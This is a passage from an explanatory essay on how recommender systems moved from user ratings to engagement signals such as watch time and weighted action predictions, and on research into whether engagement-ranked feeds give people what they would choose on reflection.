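| Correlation around 4, cut-off 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Similar artists instead of similar people, cut-off 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

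The baseline did reasonably well over all ratings because most artists' averages were close to 4. It did much worse where accuracy mattered, with an average error of 2.1 points on artists people rated 6 or 7. The correlation around 4 cut the error on extreme ratings by a third, and with a cut-off of 0.6 it could still make predictions for nine ratings in ten. Shardanand and Maes doubted that any method could get the error much below about one point, because people who rate the same artist twice do not always give the same score. Nobody had yet measured how much those scores varied.

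This is good evidence that people with similar past ratings will agree about other artists, but weaker evidence that Ringo helped users discover music, which was the point of the service. Ringo asked people not to rate artists they didn't know, so the hidden ratings were largely for music that users had already found on their own. As more people joined, the operators' mail shifted from complaints to messages calling Ringo "unnervingly accurate", which suggests that the recommendations were useful too. But disappointed users who never came back may not have written at all.

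Users could also correct Ringo. Many found its first suggestions poor and often needed one or two more rounds of rating before it worked well for them. Someone who disliked a recommended band could give it a 2, which might radically change the group of listeners that Ringo used for later predictions. But users had to put in the effort. The median user in the test data still had 75 rated artists after the researchers hid a fifth of the ratings.

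Shardanand and Maes end the paper by saying they had not begun to explore the interesting and controversial "social and economical implications" of such systems.

### News filters that reproduced

The news agents from the same group came closer to Negroponte's personal newspaper. *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* (Sheth, 1994), a master's thesis that Maes supervised, describes Newt, short for News Tailor, which selected articles from Usenet, a large collection of internet discussion groups and news feeds. A reader could have several agents, perhaps one for business and one for sport. Each agent was a population of small profiles competing to find good articles.

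A profile lists newsgroups to search and keywords to look for, with a weight for each. It scores an article by how closely the article's words match its keywords. When the reader presses the plus or minus button beside an article, the profile that found it shifts its keyword weights towards or away from that article, and the profile's "fitness", a running score of how well it has served the reader, goes up or down.

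Newt periodically creates a new generation of profiles. It keeps the fittest, deletes the rest, and fills the gaps through crossover and mutation. In crossover, two successful profiles swap parts, so a new profile might combine the newsgroups of one with the keywords of the other. In mutation, a copy of a successful profile replaces one of its newsgroups with a similar one. For example, if a reader has been approving articles about Japanese banks, a mutated profile might search for the same keywords in a newsgroup about Korea, and survive if the reader likes what it finds.

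Sheth included the breeding of new profiles because people's interests change. A filter that learns only from what it has already shown may get better at serving interests the reader no longer has. In Sheth's experiments, the plus and minus buttons alone were enough to teach Newt a steady interest, but not enough for it to keep up when interests changed. Breeding new profiles helped with that, but some of the new profiles will bring back articles that the reader doesn't want and has to reject.

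This kind of selection favours profiles with high fitness, and in Newt fitness depends only on the reader's ratings. A profile that found long, infuriating articles would gain nothing from the time the reader spent on them, and would lose fitness if the reader then pressed minus. Readers could also open a profile and edit it by hand. Sheth wrote that designers must take precautions so that "complete control over the user profile rests with the user". But the breeding procedure doesn't depend on these protections. It would run just as well if somebody replaced the ratings with the number of minutes spent reading, and it would then favour the profile that found the infuriating articles.

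Maes described a less protected version in the 1995 article. Agents across the network would form an electronic ecosystem, in which those that were "of service to users or to other agents" would survive and reproduce. She expected parasites to evolve, as they do in nature. Because serving other agents was enough, an agent could survive by supplying a shop's agent with customers, even if no user ever approved of it.

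### From ratings to reading time

Ratings put the user in charge, but they are tedious to give. This is especially true for news, since a reader may see dozens of articles a day and most are worthless by the next week. The alternative is to use implicit signals, meaning behaviour taken as a sign of preference, such as a click or time spent on a page. Maes and Kozierok's mail agent already did this. It counted it as feedback when a user read messages in a different order from the one it had proposed.

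Henry Lieberman, a colleague of Maes at the Media Lab, applied the idea to the web in *Letizia* (1995), an agent that ran alongside a browser. While the user read one page, Letizia followed the links on it and recommended the linked pages that best matched the user's interests. It inferred these interests from ordinary browsing, without asking for ratings. Bookmarking a page was strong evidence of interest. Following a link was weaker evidence, because people cannot know what is behind a link until they open it, and going straight back suggested that the page had disappointed them. Letizia only made recommendations, so the user still decided where to go.

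These rules of thumb are plausible guesses about what behaviour means. Masahiro Morita and Yoichi Shinoda had tested one such guess in 1994, in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*. They had eight people read Usenet news for six weeks and rate the articles, and found that the readers spent longer on articles they rated as interesting. Reading time had very little to do with an article's length. The most useful cut-off was 20 seconds of reading time, which selected about 30% of the interesting articles. About 70% of the articles it selected were interesting.

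Konstan, Riedl and their colleagues came to a similar conclusion on a larger scale with GroupLens, a university-built collaborative filter for Usenet news. Its users rated articles from 1 to 5. In *GroupLens*, a 1997 article about a public trial, they reported that predictions from reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions from ratings. Reading time also gave them far more data, since everyone who opens an article spends some time on it and few people rate it. They confirmed that the link between reading time and ratings held for articles of different lengths.

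It was reasonable to conclude from this that a news filter could do without most of its ratings. But both studies needed ratings to measure how well reading time, which was easier to collect, matched readers' own judgements. A system that collects only reading time can't make that comparison.

Reading time can also mislead when a program uses it to choose what people see. Neither study could have found this, because the people who wrote for Usenet gained nothing if readers lingered, and neither experiment tried to make anyone read for longer. Suppose someone asks a newsgroup how to fix a printer. A good answer might take 15 seconds to read, while a furious argument about printer manufacturers might take four minutes. A 20-second cut-off gets both wrong, which does little harm if such cases are rare. But a program that looks for whatever holds people longest, as recommenders trained on watch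 time later did on video sites, will keep finding the arguments. Reading time can be an accurate signal on average for the articles people happen to come across and still be misleading about the ones they spend longest on, which are the ones such a program selects.

### Who defines "better"?

In the 1995 article, Maes left open whether an agent should copy its owner's bad habits or teach better ones, and who would decide what counts as better. This is a problem for an agent that learns by watching, because it works best where people repeat themselves but can't tell a bad habit from a good one. It stores the same pair of situation and action whether someone deliberately set a letter aside or was afraid to open it.

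Ratings narrow the gap between behaviour and considered preference, because a person has to stop and think before giving a score, but they do not close it. A reader may press plus on a piece of gossip because it was fun and still not want ten more like it the next morning. Ringo asked people how much they liked to listen to an artist, which is a sensible question about music. An agent that asked the same question about news would learn what people enjoy reading, but not what they want to have read by the end of the week.

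Still, there are good reasons for an agent to follow behaviour. People often describe themselves as they would like to be, and an agent that believed them might recommend documentaries they never finish. An assistant that tried to improve its employer would also be irritating. The second option in Maes's question is riskier than the first in one respect, because somebody has to set the standard. The agent still works for the user if the user sets it, but a company that sets it can describe almost anything it wants from people as a better habit. Designers in the 1990s had to guess whether people prefer what they say they want to what they click on, because experiments on that question came much later.

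These systems mostly let the user overrule the agent. The mail agent's user could read the report and tell the agent not to do something again, or raise the do-it threshold. When the scheduling agent made a bad suggestion, it asked the user whether it had misjudged the importance of a certain person or topic. Newt had buttons and editable profiles. These controls help much less when an agent predicts its user's habits correctly than when it gets them wrong, because people rarely complain when software does what they usually do.

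The mail agent did let users describe what they wished they did, by making up an example and showing the agent how to handle it. Suppose a manager means to answer complaints on the same day but usually leaves them for a week. The manager could create an imaginary complaint and drag it into a folder called "today". But the agent would store this one example alongside dozens of real complaints that never went into the folder. Maes and Kozierok list the treatment of such hypothetical examples among their unresolved questions, and mention that Kozierok was working on fixed rules as one way to handle them. Without such a rule, the agent would eventually delete the imaginary complaint. To keep up with changing habits, it removes its oldest example whenever its memory is full, and each complaint the manager leaves for a week adds a new one.

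## How did recommenders come to be trained on engagement?

Shardanand and Maes tested Ringo by hiding some of each listener's ratings and predicting them from the rest. In 2006 Netflix, which then mostly rented out DVDs by post, turned this kind of test into a public contest. It released 100 million of its customers' star ratings, held others back, and offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict the hidden ones 10% more accurately than its own system did. More than 5,000 teams registered before Netflix awarded the prize in 2009 (Jannach, Resnick and colleagues, *Recommender Systems*, 2016).

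### What the Netflix Prize measured

The contest measured accuracy by the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(Σ(predicted − actual)² ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of hidden ratings. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for films that a customer rated 5, 3 and 3, its errors are −1, 0 and 2. The squares add up to 5, and √(5/3) is about 1.29. Because the errors are squared, one miss by two stars adds as much to the sum as four misses by one star.

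A program could do well on this measure and still recommend badly. RMSE gives equal weight to every film, but a service only shows people the films near the top of their list, so errors in the predicted ratings for the rest hardly matter. As with Ringo, the hidden ratings were also mostly for films people had chosen themselves, and people are more likely to rate films they love or hate. Jannach and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of songs that researchers had picked at random were very different from their ratings of songs they had chosen to rate.

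Even a perfect prediction may be useless. If someone loved the first two films of a series, a program can safely predict five stars for the third, but they were going to watch it anyway. Netflix later said there were "much better ways to help people find videos to watch" than looking for high predicted ratings.

Companies had good reasons to stop treating predicted ratings as the goal. They increasingly judged their recommenders by A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to the new version or the old one and compare what the two groups do. Jannach and colleagues list the usual measures as sales, activity on the site, return visits and renewed subscriptions. An A/B test shows how people respond to real recommendations, which the Netflix Prize could not. But companies were now measuring customers' value to the business instead of their opinions.

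### From clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, YouTube was choosing videos by the number of clicks they received. The team's top priority was views, and it used machine learning to get more of them. Views rose sharply, but Business Insider reported that the team noticed people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing them.

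In March 2012 YouTube announced that time watched would matter more than clicks in its recommendations. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly landed on it while changing channels. A click shows only that the title and thumbnail tempted the viewer. Uploaders had learned to exploit this, and YouTube's later post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* mentions thumbnails of cleavage.

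The second post gives several reasons for the change. People who watched more were presumably happier with what they had found, creators would get more attentive audiences, and YouTube's partners would have more opportunities to earn revenue. It also says that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", since its viewers watched 4 billion hours a month but the average household spent several hours a day watching television.

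Ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks was probably an improvement for viewers. Someone who has watched a video to the end has at least seen what it contains, and a misleading thumbnail does little for a video's ranking if everybody leaves after ten seconds. But watching more is a sign that viewers are happier only if they came to watch more. YouTube wrote that it was optimising for longer viewing sessions, not for long videos, so a short tutorial on mending a tap could still do well if people stayed to watch other videos, but would do worst if they left straight away to mend the tap.

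### How a model learns to predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system built from two neural networks. The first cut millions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit a user, and the second scored those in more detail. Users could press thumbs up or thumbs down, but the engineers trained the first network on which videos people finished, because they had orders of magnitude more of this data. They admitted that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction" and relied on noisy implicit signals instead.

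"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" calls the training task a "surrogate problem", meaning a problem that engineers can solve in place of the one they care about. Its classic example is the assumption that accurate rating predictions lead to good film recommendations. YouTube's own surrogate was to predict the next video a user would watch, and it failed in one case the paper describes. When a user had just searched for Taylor Swift, the network predicted the videos on the search results page, so it filled the homepage with the results of the user's last search. These predictions were accurate, but they made a very poor homepage. The engineers fixed the problem by withholding the order of the user's searches from the network.

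"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" (Covington et al., 2016) reports that YouTube relied on live A/B tests to make the final judgment of a model. The tests measured click-through rate, watch time and other forms of engagement. Such a test will show when people ignore a homepage, but a homepage that keeps them watching longer than they would like will score well.

To predict watch time, the engineers slightly changed logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The method gives a video a score *s* and converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *e*ˢ. If YouTube shows a video to *N* similar users and *k* of them click, ordinary training would fit odds of *k*/(*N* − *k*), or clicks divided by non-clicks.

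In the weighted version, a click that led to *T* minutes of viewing counts *T* times, and each non-click still counts once. Training looks for the *p* that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(Σ*T*) log *p* − (*N* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)

Here Σ*T* is the total number of minutes watched. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that Σ*T*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Rearranging this gives the odds:

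*e*ˢ = *p*/(1 − *p*) = Σ*T*/(*N* − *k*)

The average watch time each time YouTube shows the video, counting zero for people who do not click, is E[*T*] = Σ*T*/*N*, and the click rate is *P* = *k*/*N*. Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by *N* gives:

*e*ˢ = E[*T*]/(1 − *P*) ≈ E[*T*] × (1 + *P*) ≈ E[*T*]

Both approximations hold when *P* is small, as it usually is on a page that offers many videos. Ranking videos by *e*ˢ is therefore close to ranking them by expected watch time.

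For example, suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a lurid thumbnail, and 50 people click but watch for only one minute on average. The second gets 20 clicks, and those people watch for five minutes on average. Ordinary logistic regression gives odds of 50/950, or 0.053, for the first and 20/980, or 0.020, for the second, so the first ranks higher. Weighting each click by minutes watched leaves the first at 50/950 but raises the second to 100/980, or 0.102, so the second ranks higher. These weighted odds are close to the true averages of 0.050 and 0.100 minutes watched per showing.

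The odds are a less accurate estimate of expected watch time where people start most of the videos they see, as in an app that plays them automatically. With a click rate of one half, the odds are twice the expected watch time. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) calls weighting by viewing time "commonly employed" and proposes predicting the time directly, with a loss function better suited to the data. It describes the goal as viewing time "and, consequently, revenue".

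### Adding up predicted actions

People on a social network do more than watch. They like, comment, share and follow, and a feed has to combine all of this into one order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected what 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions knew about how this works. The core of the ranking is typically a weighted sum:

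score = *w*₁ × *P*(action 1) + *w*₂ × *P*(action 2) + …

Each *P* is the predicted probability that this particular user will take an action on this particular post, and each *w* is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.05. If only likes count, A comes first, by 0.10 to 0.04. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15, the scores are:

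A: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25

B: 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.79

B now wins by a wide margin, and would win with any comment weight above 1.5. The order changed because somebody at the company decided that comments matter more; the predictions are the same and may be perfectly accurate. B also gets the same score whether the expected comment is a congratulation or an insult.

Engagement affects a feed in several places. Engineers train models to predict it, and other people set the weights. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. They then judge a team over six to twelve months by comparing ordinary users with a holdout group that did not get the team's changes. The overarching goals are company-wide, such as revenue or the number of daily users.

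Companies often want to find the weights that bring the most people back in the long run, but they do not really know how. Each experiment has to be large and long, so they can try only a few combinations. Data from ordinary use is plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ from others in many ways besides commenting. Participants at the workshop knew of no agreed method, so companies have to rely a good deal on judgement.

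### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", known inside the company as MSI. The feed would show more posts that friends and family were likely to talk about and fewer videos and articles that people consumed passively. Zuckerberg argued that this was better for people's well-being and expected the change to reduce the time they spent on the site. The stated aim was fairly close to what people might choose on reflection.

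To rank posts, Facebook needed something it could count. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on leaked documents, that the company's point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment. The points also depended on how closely the people involved were connected. This is the same kind of formula as in the example of posts A and B, but with an even larger weight on comments.

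Facebook's own tests showed little sign that users were better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Later results for satisfaction with the feed and its relevance were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people showed no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

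These results do not rule out larger effects, good or bad. Questions about general well-being are too noisy to detect small changes, and a holdout test cannot measure what happens when publishers change what they write. If a newspaper starts posting angrier headlines because they attract comments, people in both groups will see them. The Journal reported that Facebook's data scientists had warned of this sort of side effect on politics and news.

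In 2021 Facebook removed "all weight by which we uprank a post" based on predicted comments or shares for posts about civic matters. Leaked analyses had repeatedly found that the most engaging civic and health posts were of low quality. In a 2020 study, the posts with the highest reach were also more likely than average to be ones that users called "bad for the world". The change was a considerable retreat for Facebook, which had treated comments as the sign of a meaningful interaction, but it applied only to civic posts.

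### X publishes its weights

Outsiders usually learn about ranking weights from leaks, but Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. CSMaP, a New York University research centre on social media and politics, worked out that a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to counted 75 times as much as a retweet. An analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute noted with approval that the formula did not seem to use predictions of dwell time, which is how long a user pauses on a post. It argued that ranking by such involuntary behaviour would favour trashy posts that people cannot help staring at.

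The company, now called X, published a new version of its algorithm in January 2026. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), researchers said the release would not help anyone understand how the site worked. X (2026) gave a fuller description with an update in May. It explains that a model based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what the user will do with each new post. The final score is again a weighted sum of these predictions. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so nobody specifies in advance what makes a post relevant, but people at X still choose the weights.

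X added the working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
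| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X added this explanation the next day, after many people had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012. The weights are therefore a poor guide to what X values most without knowing how common each action is.

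Dwell time is now part of the formula, though the Knight analysis had welcomed its absence in 2023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including the number of seconds a viewer will spend on a post, which has a weight of 0.004 per second. If that prediction enters the formula in plain seconds, ten seconds of expected viewing adds 0.04 to a post's score, more than the 0.025 added by a 5% chance of a like.

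After computing the sum, X reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and spreads out similar posts. It also raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other, which is a little like Facebook's 2018 change.

Peter Mick, who also reads the releases with an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone to −55.72. He also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count for a post labelled as reply bait, although the public code does not show whether the last switch is on. If it is, X has run into the same problem YouTube had with thumbnails, which is that people start asking for an action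 once they know it counts.

X's formula serves users better than a count of clicks would, because it subtracts points for posts they are likely to reject. The "Not interested" option is similar to the minus button in Sheth's Newt. But most people scroll past a post they dislike without pressing anything, and someone who spends an hour arguing furiously raises the scores of similar posts.

### Why companies rank by engagement

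Companies' first argument for using engagement is that clicks and viewing times are plentiful and very easy to collect, while only a few people answer surveys. The GroupLens researchers began their case for reading time in the same way.

The stronger part of the case is that people use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users they had kept on a mostly chronological feed for months or years spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. In published experiments from 2020, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. On Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

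Chronological feeds did not always show people better content either. In the 2020 experiments, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This suggests that removing the ranking would not solve the problem. It is weaker evidence in favour of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds also used filters and quality scores, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of predicted engagement.

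Large platforms use many such corrections. One is a quality score, which rates a post as clickbait, spam or reliable news, for instance, regardless of who is looking at it. These scores often conflict with engagement in the short run. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

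The conflict can disappear over a longer period. When Facebook removed some quality scores from a random group's feeds, the group viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month but was less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. A company that judged these changes by the usual one- or two-week test would have made the wrong choice even for its own business.

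### Asking people again

The other main correction brings back explicit ratings through surveys. OutlierKit, which sells tools to video makers, quotes a post by Goodrow about surveys in which some viewers score a video out of five. YouTube counts the viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the score is at least four. Most viewers never see the survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have answered. Fortune (2019) had earlier reported on new internal measures at YouTube, including "quality watch time", but the company would not say whether it had dropped its old measure. According to OutlierKit, YouTube added satisfaction to watch time and still uses both.

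Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, has since described the aim as long-term value to the user, which the company judges by whether people come back and feel that their visit was worthwhile. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable", he told an interviewer, according to PPC Land, giving the example of a viewer who waits for a payoff that never comes. The importance of each signal varies between people, and even for the same person. YouTube has moved a long way from 2012, when it treated more watching as evidence that people were happier.

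Surveys are now common elsewhere too. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used surveys about individual posts, and X's code reserves a place in the feed for such a survey. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used surveys to rank political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

But the models that predict survey answers are rather weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. The surveys are also hard to word. Several people at the workshop said that nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on five-point scales. One of YouTube's surveys dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

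A company must also decide which survey questions to use. Several platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. When a company chooses a question because the answers agree with its own scores, those answers are weak evidence that users share its idea of quality.

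Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys keeps people coming back, although several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term use. They note that companies have other reasons to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators and their own ethics. But a company that chooses its ranking by retention would see survey-based ranking as a failure if it helped people find what they needed and leave sooner, unless they also came back more often.

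## Does engagement ranking give people what they would choose on reflection?

People can spend longer on each visit to a ranked feed while getting less out of it, although their heavier use of these feeds is a good argument for ranking if they mostly do what they want.

If feeds show people things they would not choose on reflection, that does not mean feeds make their lives worse, and neither would mean that feeds damage society. For example, people could waste many evenings on harmless cat videos without any effect on elections.

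### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it away. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad, but the host can't distinguish the two cases from the empty bowl alone.

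Kleinberg and colleagues model the user of a service as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post or video has a probability *p*, which they call its "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive side. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay.

The reflective side also enjoys the content, but only for a while. After each item it wants to continue with probability *q*, and otherwise it has had enough. While its interest lasts, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. This gives two formulas for an average visit:

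items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user's reflective side wants. The second covers the rest of the visit, when the user stays only because one item after another appeals to the impulsive side.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. If nothing on the service is moreish, the user sees 10 items and gains 0.5 from each, so the visit is worth 5. If the company raises *p* to 0.8, the user sees 4 more items (0.8/0.2) and loses 1 on each, so the visit is 40% longer but worth only 1.

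| Content | *p* | *q* | Items seen | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

A company that counts only items per visit sees the same increase, from 10 to 14, whether it has made its content very moreish or interesting for longer. If it keeps raising *p*, visits grow to about 15 items. Above five-sixths, they stop, because a visit would leave the user worse off and the user's reflective side no longer opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". When only moreishness changes, time on the service peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from it.

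The model also gives some reason to doubt that return visits measure whether people are getting what they want. In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who comes back must be gaining something, but the user comes back just as reliably for a gain of 1 as for a gain of 5. Real people presumably return a little less often as a service gets worse, so a company's figures on return visits may be more informative than those in the model.

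Moreish content is not always bad for the user, because things that tempt people are often enjoyable too. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the visit from 10 items to 11 and increases its value from 5 to 6. At 0.8 the user sees 14 items, but the value has fallen to 4.2, and at about 0.9 it reaches zero. A company would be right to treat the first small rise in engagement as good news, and would go wrong only if it kept raising *p*.

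Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy. They add that a browser plug-in that reordered a site purely for its user's benefit would have the same problem if it had only behaviour to go on. Maes's agents were also meant to serve only their users, and to learn largely by watching them. The model implies that such an agent could keep its user reading for too long, even without advertisers.

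A model like this shows that an outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is debatable. Someone who means to spend the evening on a report and watches an hour of comedy instead may decide the next day that the comedy was the better idea.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied how far a real feed departs from what people say they want. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets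 in random order and reported, for each one, how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
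| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Over all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked to the latest posts from accounts they followed. The advantage was tiny for a system that could draw on the whole network and a long record of each person's behaviour. On politics, the ranking did worse than the chronological order. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so for political tweets at least, people's behaviour did not match their stated preference.

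The comparison may understate the effect of ranking. People often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, and authors learn which tweets get attention, so by 2023 ranking had probably influenced the chronological feed too. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

Milli and colleagues then tried a feed ordered by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. The tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's, and were less partisan.

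Unfortunately, it achieved this mostly by showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own party, but about as much towards the other party as before. It did not significantly improve how people felt about the other side compared with Twitter's own ranking.

Asking people what they want doesn't always favour their own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which the groups were racial or religious. There, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may scroll past members of another religion out of habit but avoid the other party on purpose. If so, a feed that followed their considered preferences would still be politically one-sided.

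Many tweets had the same score. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. This rule follows the researchers' judgement about what is good for people, but it applies only where users expressed no preference. The study also covered only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. People might well accept polite tweets from their opponents if there were more to choose from.

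Asking about one tweet at a time also has the same weakness as Newt's plus button, since someone could truthfully say they want each tweet and still regret reading them all. Some participants were probably tired by the twentieth tweet.

### Switching the ranking off

A feed that makes people angrier at their political opponents might also make politics worse. Researchers usually test for this by measuring affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. They ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

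*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments run with Meta around the 2020 American election, in which a random group of consenting users got chronological feeds and spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), these users spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, both of which rank what they show. This could mean that people like ranked feeds, or that they found other feeds they had trouble resisting.

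On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in political knowledge. If uncivil posts were making users hate the other party, affective polarisation should have fallen. Iyer describes two companion Facebook experiments, one that removed all reshared posts and one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation.

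Meta helped design these studies. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its observer, called them rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking while the experiment was running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period. In the experiment, the ranked feed showed 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, and the emergency changes may explain a good part of that difference. However, the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and covered slightly different dates.

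The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. This weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, and makes the results on attitudes somewhat harder to interpret.

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and if those feeds had already affected their opinions, three months without ranking might not undo the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, without help from X. Before the experiment, about three quarters had used the ranked feed and a quarter the chronological one.

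Switching the ranking off changed none of the measured political attitudes, which agrees with the results from Facebook and Instagram, but switching it on changed some. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

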